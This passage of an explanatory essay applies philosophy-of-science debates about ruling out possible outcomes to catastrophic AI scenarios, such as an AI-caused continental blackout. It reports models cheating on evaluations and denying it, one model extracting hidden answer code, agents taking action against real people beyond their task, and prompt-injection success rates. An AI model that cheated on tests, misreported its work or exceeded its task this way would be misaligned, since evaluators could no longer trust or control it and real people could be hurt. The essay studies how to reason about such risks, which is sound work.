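# Falsifying catastrophic AI risk scenarios with ordinary evaluation evidence

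## What does it mean to rule out a catastrophic AI scenario?

AI evaluations test what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable systems run them routinely, as do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests some models before launch. Most evaluations serve a practical purpose, such as deciding whether a model is fit for release. But people also cite the results in arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, where it is often unclear what a given result rules out.

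"Catastrophe" has a rough threshold in this literature. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Threats to humanity's long-term future are a narrower category of catastrophic risk.

### Three routes to one disaster

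A scenario is a described course of events that leads to a stated outcome. "AI kills millions of people" is an outcome, and it becomes part of a scenario only when the description includes how it happens. The philosopher Gregor Betz uses the word slightly more narrowly in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), where scenarios depict developments that people consider possible. The wider sense is more useful for asking what evidence can rule out, because it allows for scenarios that later turn out to be impossible.

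Suppose electricity and water fail across a continent and stay off long enough for several million people to die. Here are three imaginary ways AI could cause this.

In the rogue-system scenario, one highly capable system comes out of training with an aim its developers did not intend, and attacks the power grid because a blackout serves that aim. In the misuse scenario, a person who wants a blackout gets a capable system to break into the grid's control networks. In the many-agents scenario, thousands of weaker AI agents (programs that take actions on computers as well as answering questions) bring down the grid by sharing what they find and dividing up an attack that no single system could manage.

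These three make up a scenario class, meaning a set of scenarios with the same kind of outcome and different routes to it.

A threat model adds the detail that a story leaves out: who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities and access. Its main use is to turn a story into a list of conditions that one can check. Three of these conditions matter for the blackout. "Long unaided work" means the AI keeps at a difficult task for hours or weeks without human help. "An unintended aim" means it pursues something neither its developer nor its user asked for. "Access to outside systems" means it can reach and act on computers beyond the ones its operators set aside for it.

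| Condition | Rogue system | Misuse | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unaided work | Needed | Not needed: the person can steer, correct and restart the system | Needed of the group, though each agent may do only short tasks |
| An unintended aim | Needed | Not needed: the aim is the person's own | Needed of the group, though no single agent has to hold it |
| Access to outside systems | Needed | Needed, since the system does the breaking in | Needed |

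Small changes to a scenario change its entries in the table. If the person in the misuse scenario only asks for advice and types every command by hand, the system needs no access at all. That would be a different scenario in the same class, with its own threat model. In the table's versions, access is the only condition that all three scenarios share without qualification, so anyone hoping to refute a whole class with one observation would naturally target it.

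### Verified, refuted and open

To rule out a scenario, one has to check it against background knowledge, which is everything people currently accept about the system and the world. For the blackout, this includes how grid operators run their control networks, how long the backup generators last, and what the AI system scored on its tests. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, adds that these are, strictly, "knowledge claims", and some of them may be false.

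A scenario is a verified possibility once someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge. It is a refuted possibility once someone has shown that it contradicts background knowledge (Betz's word is "falsified"). It is an open possibility if someone has stated it and nobody has yet shown either.

Refuting the misuse scenario is harder than verifying it, but would give a much stronger result. A refutation would show that the scenario is false, given K. Verification would show only that nothing in K rules the scenario out, not that anyone will ever cause the blackout, or even that a blackout is likely.

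Logically, S either contradicts K or it doesn't, so "open" describes how far the investigators have got rather than anything about the grid or the AI. Curry (2019), a climate scientist summarising Betz's earlier work, remarks that these unverified possibilities may be the most informative ones for managing risk. People can easily overlook them by committing what Betz calls the "verificationist fallacy", which is to conclude that any outcome outside the range shown to be possible is impossible. In AI, the equivalent would be to conclude that weak agents can't take down a grid because nobody has demonstrated how they could.

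Refuting every stated route to an outcome rules out the outcome only if the list of routes is complete. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running, physicists examined the worry that it might create stable microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. The safety group argued that no consistent physical account allowed for such black holes. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that there might be an account that allows for them which nobody had yet written down.

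For AI, there is little reason to think the list of scenarios is complete. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies focus on risk categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. So even completely refuting the three blackout scenarios would not rule out a fourth that nobody has thought of.

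### What people know and what the world allows

For all a burglar knows, 4719 may be the combination to the safe in front of her. But the lock's setting determines whether 4719 opens it.

The burglar's "may" expresses epistemic possibility, or consistency with what someone knows. The setting of the lock determines objective possibility, or what the world allows, which philosophers often call "real possibility". Verified, refuted and open are epistemic statuses, since each is relative to K. But people who worry about a blackout want to know whether one is objectively possible.

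*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* contains a short account of how to get from one to the other, and the requirements differ by direction:

- To claim that S is objectively possible, one needs S to be consistent with K, and K to be complete, in the sense that it includes everything that can be known about S.
- To claim that S is objectively impossible, one needs S to contradict K, and K to be correct.

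In the misuse scenario, everything the experts know about the grid might be consistent with the attack, even though an undocumented manual switch would stop it. Because their knowledge is incomplete, they would verify a scenario that is actually impossible. Alternatively, K might include the claim that no available model can break into a well-defended network. That claim contradicts the scenario, so the experts would reason validly in refuting the scenario. But if the claim is wrong, the blackout was objectively possible.

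A test result becomes part of K, so it bears directly on epistemic possibility. It bears on objective possibility only to the extent that the rest of K is sound, and people tend to treat some of the rest as part of the result. For example, the claim that "the model cannot do it" goes beyond the observation that the model failed in every attempt, because it also assumes that the testers gave the model a fair chance.

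The philosopher of science Katzav does not accept consistency with K as the right standard. *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* starts from the usual definition, on which a proposition is epistemically possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it. Katzav objects that a proposition can then count as possible merely because people are ignorant. For all a six-year-old knows, the child next door has hacked into her offline Minecraft world and improves the graphics at night while the computer is off, but nobody should plan around that. Katzav also finds Betz's standard, consistency with everything we know, too demanding, because in practice no one can check a prediction against all of it. He proposes instead that a proposition is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits knowledge that at least roughly captures the circumstances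 and mechanisms of the domain.

The objection has some merit for AI. Where background knowledge is thin, most scenarios are consistent with it. Distinguishing "open" from "verified" solves part of the problem, because a scenario with no known contradiction then counts only as open. But the distinction does not help anyone decide which of the many open scenarios deserve attention.

### The evidence that evaluations produce

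Ordinary evaluation evidence comes in four kinds, and they bear on different rows of the table.

Capability tests measure what a system can do when someone sets it a task and tries to get its best performance. A recent example used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers gave the models only an objective. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

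After that result, nobody can refute the rogue-system scenario by claiming that AI systems working unaided lose track of a task after an hour or two. But the result doesn't show that they could keep going for weeks against a real grid. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both can be right, because the models may be capable of more than they showed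 and a live network may be harder to attack than the simulated one.

Behaviour tests look at what a system does when it has a choice. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on an AISI study of whether leading models cheat on cyber tasks. AISI tested five models and found that all of them cheated, and few admitted it when questioned. This is only weak evidence for the unintended aim. The testers did not want the models to cheat, and the denials make it look worse, but cheating on a task is very far from having an aim that a continental blackout would serve.

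Safeguard tests measure how well a model's barriers prevent harmful use, for example by counting how often an attacker gets past them. The security company Gray Swan attacks models with prompts containing instructions designed to change the models' behaviour. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives success rates for these attacks of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These are a vendor's figures reported second-hand, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. But the gap is large enough that this uncertainty matters little, and a safeguard result for one model is very weak evidence about another.

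Deployment records, such as incident reports and logs, cover what happens in real use. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. So people already use AI against large public institutions, which is one part of the misuse scenario. The article gives no sign of harm close to the scale of the blackout. Deployment records are more realistic than any simulation, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported.

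Some evidence falls between these kinds. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of an incident in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. The incident is relevant to the blackout because the agents could reach outside systems without breaking out of anything. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it.

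### Ruling out, making less likely, blocking

People use this evidence to argue that a scenario cannot happen given what we know, that it has become less probable, or that a safeguard would stop it. They do not always distinguish between these three claims.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers use in safety cases, and these match the three claims fairly well. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the scenario needs that capability, a sound inability argument rules the scenario out. In an alignment argument, developers claim that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, which is a claim about probability. In a control argument, they accept that the model may have the capability but claim that mitigations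 would prevent the harm.

Showing that a scenario is improbable does not rule it out. If an attacker could keep trying, and each attempt independently had the 2.3% success rate, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.977ⁿ, or about 50% after thirty attempts and about 90% after a hundred. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the actual probabilities will differ. But a low success rate per attempt rules out very little when attempts are easy to repeat.

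Often there isn't even a rate. Betz warns against drawing probabilities from expert judgement when nobody has shown that the experts are good at the specific question, and nobody has a track record in forecasting AI-caused blackouts. Someone who says that a clean test has made the blackout less likely may well be right, but have no defensible estimate of how much less likely.

A claim that a safeguard blocks misuse holds only while the safeguard is in place. AISI routinely switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy to see what the models could do without them. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, could try to do the same. Suppose a developer could prove that its filter caught every request to attack a power grid. That would refute the misuse scenario in which the filter is running, but leave open the one in which someone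 steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

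## How do scientists show that a feared outcome is possible or impossible?

Climate scientists advise governments about outcomes that nobody has seen and that they can't test by experiment, such as a sea level two metres above today's. Since the late 2000s, philosophers of science have debated how these scientists should decide whether such an outcome is possible. Most of the debate concerns ice, oceans and carbon dioxide, but much of the reasoning applies to any feared outcome.

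### When probabilities run out

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty, people can say what will happen. Under risk, they can only assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. Under uncertainty, they can only say which outcomes are possible.

Curry gives climate examples of all three. Scientists are certain that adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere acts to warm the planet. They can give meaningful probabilities for how much hurricanes will strengthen if the sea surface warms by a given amount. But when she wrote in 2019, nobody had tried to put probabilities on the paths that greenhouse gas emissions might take over the century.

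Betz (2010), who works on the third category, argues in *What's the worst case?* that nobody can make reliable probabilistic predictions about the global climate. He concludes that scientists need a method for justifying claims about what is possible, including the worst case.

If 18 out of 20 models show less than a metre of sea-level rise, it doesn't follow that the probability of that outcome is 90%. Betz calls this inference the "frequency fallacy". Counting models works only if they are equally likely to be right, and if they either cover every possibility or form a random sample of all the models people could have built. He thinks nobody has good grounds for assuming any of this. His example is a 2011 review that concluded from 162 energy scenarios that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role. But a source might feature in most of the scenarios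 because the people who write them tend to think alike.

### Two rules for counting something as possible

Betz contrasts two rules for handling open scenarios, which are scenarios that nobody has yet shown either to fit or to contradict background knowledge (K). The names of both rules include "modal", which in philosophy means "relating to possibility or necessity".

- Modal inductivism: a scenario counts as possible only once someone has shown that it is consistent with K.
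- Modal falsificationism: every stated scenario counts as possible until someone shows that it contradicts K.

Modal inductivism puts the burden of proof on whoever says a scenario is possible, while modal falsificationism puts it on whoever denies that. Inductivists and falsificationists both plan for verified scenarios, but only falsificationists also plan for open ones.

Each rule has a serious drawback. Modal inductivism leaves out real dangers, because an open scenario may well be objectively possible. In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, Betz (2009) argues that this rule implicitly guided the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. He calls the rule "severely flawed". According to a 2010 post by Curry, Betz objected that the IPCC's scenarios violated the precautionary principle,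 which is roughly the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat.

Modal falsificationism, on the other hand, may leave no upper bound. Someone can state a scenario with eight degrees of warming, then one with twelve, and each stays in the range until somebody refutes it. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz accepts that climate science had found no robust upper bound for future temperature rise by this method. He concludes that governments should cut emissions even more drastically than people were then proposing, not that the method is wrong.

 

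If scientists can't establish an upper limit on the warming, a range without one accurately describes what they don't know. But scenarios are easy to propose and can take years to refute, so under this rule the range depends partly on how imaginative people are.

### The missing ice sheets

In its 2001 report, the IPCC based its whole range for future sea-level rise on climate model simulations. Those models left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Betz points out that this was clear at the time, so it was also clear that the range understated the uncertainty. No simulation produced a higher sea level because none included the process that would cause it, so it was a mistake to read the top of the range as the worst case.

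This is Betz's main example of the verificationist fallacy, which is assuming that something is impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. An AI developer would commit this fallacy by concluding that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because no tester has yet got useful help from it.

Other scientists criticised the 2001 range, and in 2013 the IPCC added upper bounds. Katzav reports that, for high emissions, climate models combined with separate models of ice sheets and glaciers gave a likely sea level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. The IPCC judged that processes missing from those models, especially the instability of ice sheets that sit on the sea bed, would add no more than a few tenths of a metre. It could not give a precise probability of exceeding the likely range.

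Betz calls these bounds "robust", but simulations by DeConto and Pollard cast doubt on them in 2016. The simulations included marine ice-cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back some of Antarctica's ice. If warming destroys the shelves, it exposes tall cliffs, which may collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. In the simulations, Antarctica alone raised sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions continued unabated. Together with the other sources, that would probably exceed the 2013 limit.

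*Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) follows the dispute that came next. Earlier work had assumed that cliffs taller than about 90 metres collapse, but this figure came from studies of static cliffs. In 2019 Clerc and colleagues modelled cliffs that form as a shelf disappears. They estimated that a shelf takes days to weeks to disappear, and that at this speed only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would collapse. Their result weakens the case for the extra metre but doesn't refute it. In a 2020 study, DeConto, Pollard and their co-authors could neither confirm nor rule out the mechanism as a main driver of Antarctic ice loss.

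The 2013 bound was much better than the top of the 2001 range because it came with a reason why the sea would not rise further. But that reason was a judgement about the processes people knew of, and modelling one more process was enough to reopen the question.

### Separate lists

Scientists face the dilemma between the two rules because they try to produce a single range of possible outcomes. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, proposes that they instead report verified, refuted and merely stated possibilities separately.

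In 2001, the IPCC could have listed the simulated sea level rises as verified, assuming the simulations were good enough to verify anything, and larger rises from melting ice sheets as open. It could have listed as refuted any rise greater than the world's land ice and warming oceans could produce. Readers would then have seen which rises scientists had shown to be possible and which they had not ruled out.

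Keeping separate lists also changes how simulations can be used. In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, Betz suggests that the main use of complex climate models may be "foreseeing future ozone-holes", or finding dangers that nobody had thought to state. A simulation can do this even if it is too unrealistic to verify anything. Betz acknowledges a drawback of the scheme, which is that standard rules for rational decisions may not work with several kinds of possibility.

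Curry divides the categories more finely and gives each a value between 0 and 1:

| Category | What puts a scenario there | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly verified | Basic theory and observations strongly support it | 1 |
| Corroborated | It has happened before under comparable conditions | 0.8 to 1 |
| Verified | Experts generally agree that it fits background knowledge | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Contingent | It depends on a model simulation and on how plausible the inputs are | 0.1 to 0.5 |
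| Borderline impossible | Experts dispute whether it fits background knowledge | 0 to 0.1 |
| Impossible | It contradicts background knowledge | 0 |

These values are not probabilities, so a scenario with a value of 1 may still be very unlikely. Curry suggests trying to lower a scenario's value by checking each link in its story and by checking the outcome, or how fast it arrives, against physical limits.

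The weak point of Curry's scale is its "borderline impossible" category, because serious disagreement among experts is enough to put a scenario there. Curry describes a survey in which 90 experts estimated the sea-level rise that the world would have an 83% chance of staying below, given 4.5°C of warming. Most answers were close to the IPCC's figure of around a metre, but six were above 2.5 metres and the highest was above 6 metres. Curry's scale classes these disputed rises as borderline impossible, while Betz would treat them as open. Betz's treatment is better for AI, because experts disagree about almost every catastrophic AI scenario and classing them all as borderline impossible would leave hardly any to investigate.

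### Refuting every story anyone has told

The Large Hadron Collider's safety group argued against every stated account of how a black hole could swallow the Earth, but not those nobody had thought of. Betz calls this the "ignoring surprise fallacy". An AI developer would commit the same fallacy in a safety case by refuting every threat model on its list and concluding that its system can't cause a catastrophe.

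The physicists also argued that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, and much denser stars, for billions of years at energies above the collider's without destroying them. This counts even against black-hole theories that nobody has written down, provided the natural collisions resemble the collider's in the relevant ways.

### Can a false model show what is possible?

Betz also identifies a common fallacy in verification, which is to treat an outcome as possible just because a model produced it. The models that climate scientists, energy planners and economists use all contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. These assumptions contradict K, so deriving an outcome from them doesn't show that the outcome is consistent with K. Likewise, if a simulated power grid leaves out the manual switches that protect real grids, an AI agent that takes it down has not verified the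 blackout scenario.

If Betz is right, very few published climate scenarios count as verified. In 2015 he looked for a way to verify more of them, using the idea of a "credible world". A perfect credible world is a description wholly consistent with our background knowledge K, and no climate model meets that standard. An imperfect credible world contains falsehoods, but every conclusion it yields on a given topic also follows from some perfect credible world.

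A road map, for example, shows the Earth as flat. An accurate globe would also show that you can drive from Leeds to York, but it wouldn't show the world ending just east of Hull, as the map does. So the map is trustworthy about routes but not about edges, and a climate model might similarly be trustworthy about average temperatures but not about extremes.

Showing this for a real model is hard. Betz's argument about rainfall requires that the model has captured the causes of past rainfall and that future causes could be similar to past ones. The inputs, such as greenhouse gases and solar activity, must each be consistent with K, and also with each other and the model. Part of the argument relies on ignorance. We know almost nothing about how some parts of the Earth system interact, so claims about those interactions can contradict little. Oddly, this makes verification easier the less we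 know. Betz regards the whole argument as demanding and problematic.

Katzav thinks the problem comes from Betz's standard of consistency with everything we know, which climate modellers can't meet. They know, for example, that ice, ocean and atmosphere affect each other, but they lack the computing power to work out everything this implies. Katzav's own standard is easier to meet because it requires only a fit with knowledge that roughly captures how the domain works.

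Katzav supports this view by looking at what climate scientists do. If a scenario were possible merely because nobody had excluded it, the extra metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica would have counted as possible before 2016, and DeConto and Pollard would not have needed to argue for it. Scientists also don't accept just any evidence that a scenario is possible. In 1980 Imbrie and Imbrie used a two-equation model to predict that a long-term cooling trend would continue for another 23,000 years. They treated the result as useful information about the effect of changes in the Earth's orbit, but drew no conclusions about what the actual climate might do. Katzav thinks global climate models earn more trust because their builders start from the equations of fluid motion and the first law of thermodynamics, add a lot of observed detail, and test the result extensively.

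Betz could reply that common practice might be a common mistake. But a standard that no one can meet leaves the verified list empty, so Katzav's is more useful. Its weakness is the vague word "roughly". The ice-cliff dispute was partly about whether a simplified ice model was good enough, and Katzav's definition doesn't settle that question.

### Should the models give probabilities after all?

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that possibilists go too far in giving up probabilities. All scientific models contain falsehoods, but they can still be informative. For example, astronomers can treat planets as points with no size and still learn how fast they move. Climate models also have a good record. Some from the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well.

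Dethier's strongest example is the study of what caused past warming. In simplified form, scientists fit the equation

Y = Σ βᵢXᵢ + υ

where Y is the observed temperature data, Xᵢ is the pattern of change that cause i would produce, βᵢ is that cause's share of the warming, and υ is the climate's natural variability. If β for greenhouse gases comes out at 0.95, they caused 95% of the warming. But the patterns Xᵢ usually come from climate models. If those models show only what is possible, then the equation shows only that greenhouse gases possibly caused the warming, and one of the best-supported findings in the field becomes a "maybe".

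He also argues that a purely possibilistic reading, which only lists the outcomes the models produced, handles extremes badly. If models behaved like random draws from the true distribution, fourteen would be needed for about an even chance that at least one showed an outcome with a 5% probability, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. Real collections of models have tended to produce too few extremes, so they would need more than fourteen. Someone who works with probabilities can widen the distribution to correct for this, but a list of outcomes gives no information about the extremes the models missed.

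Katzav replies that scientists usually can't tell what a model's past successes imply for its uncertain predictions, because the models themselves are the main tool for working this out. He says he never objected to models merely for being idealised. He gives the example of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if scientists added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that caused past collapses. All the models might therefore predict no collapse because they share a defect, and widening the distribution of their results wouldn't reliably correct for it.

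Katzav prefers possibility theory, a branch of mathematics in which agreement between models adds nothing. Each proposition p gets a value π(p), where 1 means fully possible and 0 means impossible, and at least one proposition must get 1. The possibility of a set A is the highest value of anything in it:

Π(A) = max π(p), for p in A

Suppose two independent routes lead to the same disaster. If each has a probability of 0.3, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If each has a possibility value of 0.3, the pair still has 0.3. The theory also defines necessity:

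N(A) = min (1 − π(p)), for p outside A

If A is the set of safe outcomes, then N(A) equals 1 only when every unsafe outcome has a value of 0, so a single open unsafe scenario with a value above 0 keeps N(A) below 1.

Dethier is right about past warming, where scientists can check the models against a long record. Katzav has the better case when the feared outcome depends on a process that all the models represent poorly, as catastrophes often do. Likewise, an AI benchmark score may be a good estimate of how often a model will succeed at similar tasks but a very poor estimate of whether it could keep a continent's power off for a month.

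### What carries over to AI

The two rules, the separate lists and the fallacies apply to AI with little change, because they concern how to reason from evidence rather than the climate itself. Climate science's best method of refutation is harder to transfer. It rules out an outcome by any route, including routes that nobody has described. For example, the sea cannot rise by several hundred metres this century, mainly because mass is conserved and melting all the ice on land would raise it by only tens of metres.

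AI researchers have no comparable law for calculating the most a model could ever do from its size and training data. They know how they trained the model, but they only partly understand how it produces its behaviour. Even climate science, with all its physics, has struggled to find an upper bound for warming, so a general upper bound on AI capabilities would probably be hard to find too.

Verification is often easier in AI than in climate science. Researchers can't melt Antarctica as an experiment, but AISI can give a model a simulated network and watch whether it breaks in. A successful attack shows directly that the model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't rule out success by the next model.

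Scientists may have the best chance of finding firm bounds outside the AI system. To black out a grid, an AI would have to act through switches, transformers and generators, which engineers understand far better than anyone understands a large AI model. If engineers could show that no remote command can damage a grid's transformers beyond quick repair, they would refute every scenario in which an AI, however capable, blacks out that grid for months by destroying its transformers remotely.

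## Can one observation rule out a whole class of scenarios?

The finding about transformers would refute many scenarios at once because they all require a remote command that can wreck a transformer. Tests of AI systems seldom rule out so many scenarios, though people often treat them as if they did. How many scenarios a result can rule out depends first on the form of the claim it bears on.

### Every system, some system, or a rate

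Suppose testers put AI agents in a closed-off computing environment, and let X stand for an agent escaping it. People who argue about X may be making any of three claims, and the same observation affects each claim differently.

| Claim | After one case of X | After many cases without X |
|---|---|---|
| Every sufficiently capable system will do X | Unrefuted, but far from proven | Refuted, and one sufficiently capable system that never does X is enough |
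| Some system could do X | Verified | Unrefuted, however many cases there are |
| Systems of this kind do X at rate r | More or less likely, depending on r | More or less likely, depending on r |

"No system could do X" is the negation of "some system could do X", and it is a claim about every system:

¬∃x P(x) ⇔ ∀x ¬P(x)

If a developer claims that no model can get out of the test environment and a critic claims that some model could, one escape refutes the developer's claim and verifies the critic's. A test in which no model escapes doesn't settle the disagreement.

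The philosopher Karl Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on this asymmetry between proof and disproof. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Popper concluded that scientists propose a hypothesis, deduce what it implies, and check those implications, rather than building theories up from observations.

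On this account, claims that something exists cannot be falsified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would verify it, but failing to find one cannot refute it, because there is always somewhere else to look. "Some AI system could cause a catastrophe" has the same form, so tests alone will never refute it. That is no reason to dismiss the claim, since it could still be true.

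A narrower claim is easier to refute. Someone can search a stable and show that it contains no unicorn. Similarly, testers can come close to refuting the claim that a particular model with particular tools can take over a particular simulated network within forty hours. A well-supported theory can also rule out scenarios that a search can't, as the conservation of mass rules out extreme rises in sea level.

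The claim that every sufficiently capable system will do X is often harder to refute than it looks, because its wording is vague. If a system behaves well, a defender can reply that it was not capable enough or that it will do X eventually. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to say beforehand how capable a system must be, in what circumstances it should do X, and how soon.

### Refuting a list

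A scenario class is a list joined by "or":

C = S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ

C is true if any scenario on the list is true, so refuting C means refuting every one of them.

To refute a single scenario Sᵢ, one needs an observation O that Sᵢ forbids. A scenario hardly ever forbids anything by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, A, which are the further premises needed to get a testable prediction out of it, and a system model, M. The system model is the description of the system (its weights, tools, safeguards and setting) that people rely on when they apply test results to its use. O refutes Sᵢ only if

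Sᵢ and A and M together imply not-O

One of the three blackout scenarios, the rogue-system scenario, requires a model to work for a long time without help. Testers could check for this ability by giving a model a hundred tasks that would each take a skilled person a week, and offering no help. If the model failed all of them, the result would refute the scenario, provided that the tasks were no harder than the attack would be, the testers got the model's best performance, and the model they tested was the one that would attack. Under those conditions, the scenario implies that the model should have completed at least some of the tasks.

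The many-agents scenario remains possible because, although the group must keep going for a week, each agent might do only an hour's work before handing over to another, and the testers examined one agent at a time. The misuse scenario also remains possible, because the person can step in whenever the model gets stuck.

One observation could refute all three scenarios only if it showed that a condition they all need is missing, such as access to outside systems. If testers could show that the AI cannot reach any computer beyond its own, that would rule out the rogue system, the misused system and the group of agents.

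But the list may be incomplete. The advice-only version of the misuse scenario, in which the person types every command, would not be ruled out. Betz's "ignoring surprise" fallacy applies here because a condition shared by all the scenarios people have written down may not hold in others.

One way around this is to define the class by the condition instead of the outcome. "Every blackout in which an AI system itself sends commands to the grid's computers" includes routes that nobody has thought of, and removing the AI's access to those computers rules out all of them. The conclusion is narrower, though, because the class no longer includes blackouts in which the AI only gives advice. A list can also be logically complete, for example if it divides blackouts into those where an AI sends the commands and those where it doesn't, but each half may then be too broad to refute.

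Critics sometimes complain that arguments for catastrophic AI risk are unfalsifiable because they offer many routes to the same disaster, and defenders add another whenever one is ruled out. The critics are right that a claim that disaster will happen by one of several routes is harder to refute than a claim about a single route, because it claims less. But nobody would reject "something will go wrong with this car within ten years" for being hard to refute. The critics can fairly object when defenders add a route only after evidence has ruled out the others, with no independent reason to think it would work.

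### Which premise is wrong?

When the prediction fails, at least one of Sᵢ, A and M must be false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

As the philosopher Gillies explains, the French physicist Pierre Duhem held that when a physics experiment contradicts a prediction, it counts against all the assumptions behind the prediction together, not against any one of them. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem (1954) contrasts physics with sciences that do not yet use mathematical theory, where the rules for comparing a theory with the facts are very simple. Experimenters in those sciences may only need to put aside their preconceptions, but physicists can't put aside theory because they need it to know what their instruments are measuring.

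Duhem also denied that there are crucial experiments, which are supposed to prove one theory by refuting its rival, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* notes. His objection is again that the list of possible theories may be incomplete. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. This contradicted the theory that light consists of particles, which implied the opposite, and many people thought it proved that light is a wave. That would follow only if there were no other options, but in 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets of energy, which neither side had considered in 1850.

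W. V. Quine went further. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacked the idea that every meaningful statement can be translated into statements about immediate experience. He held that experience tests our beliefs together, and that we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others. Gillies treats this claim as different from Duhem's, although the two are often combined as "the Duhem-Quine thesis". Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise argues that Duhem's position implies only that no experiment conclusively refutes a hypothesis in isolation, not that one can always save a hypothesis by making adjustments elsewhere.

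If Quine is right, people can hold on to the rogue-system scenario whatever the tests show, and developers can likewise keep claiming that their model is safe. Under Duhem's more modest thesis, people only need to check the other premises before they reject the scenario.

### The cheating model

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one of those other premises. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human, and not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a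 few minutes to a day.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it chose to score the cheating.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
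| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The model's estimate is well below a working week of about 40 hours under METR's usual rule but above it under the other two, although the model did the same things in each case. An argument that this test refutes the rogue-system scenario because the model can't do a week's work unaided would therefore depend on which rule is used.

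Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how useful the model is to someone who wants the work done properly. It is a poor way to show that the model lacks an ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding those attempts is better for this purpose, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out almost nothing at the upper end. Even a reliable figure of 11.3 hours would only mean that the model succeeds less than half the time on longer tasks, not that it always fails.

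METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable response to Duhem's problem, since other evidence can still be used when a test is broken. But the conclusion depends on how reliable those scores and that trend are. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

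### When is it fair to save a scenario?

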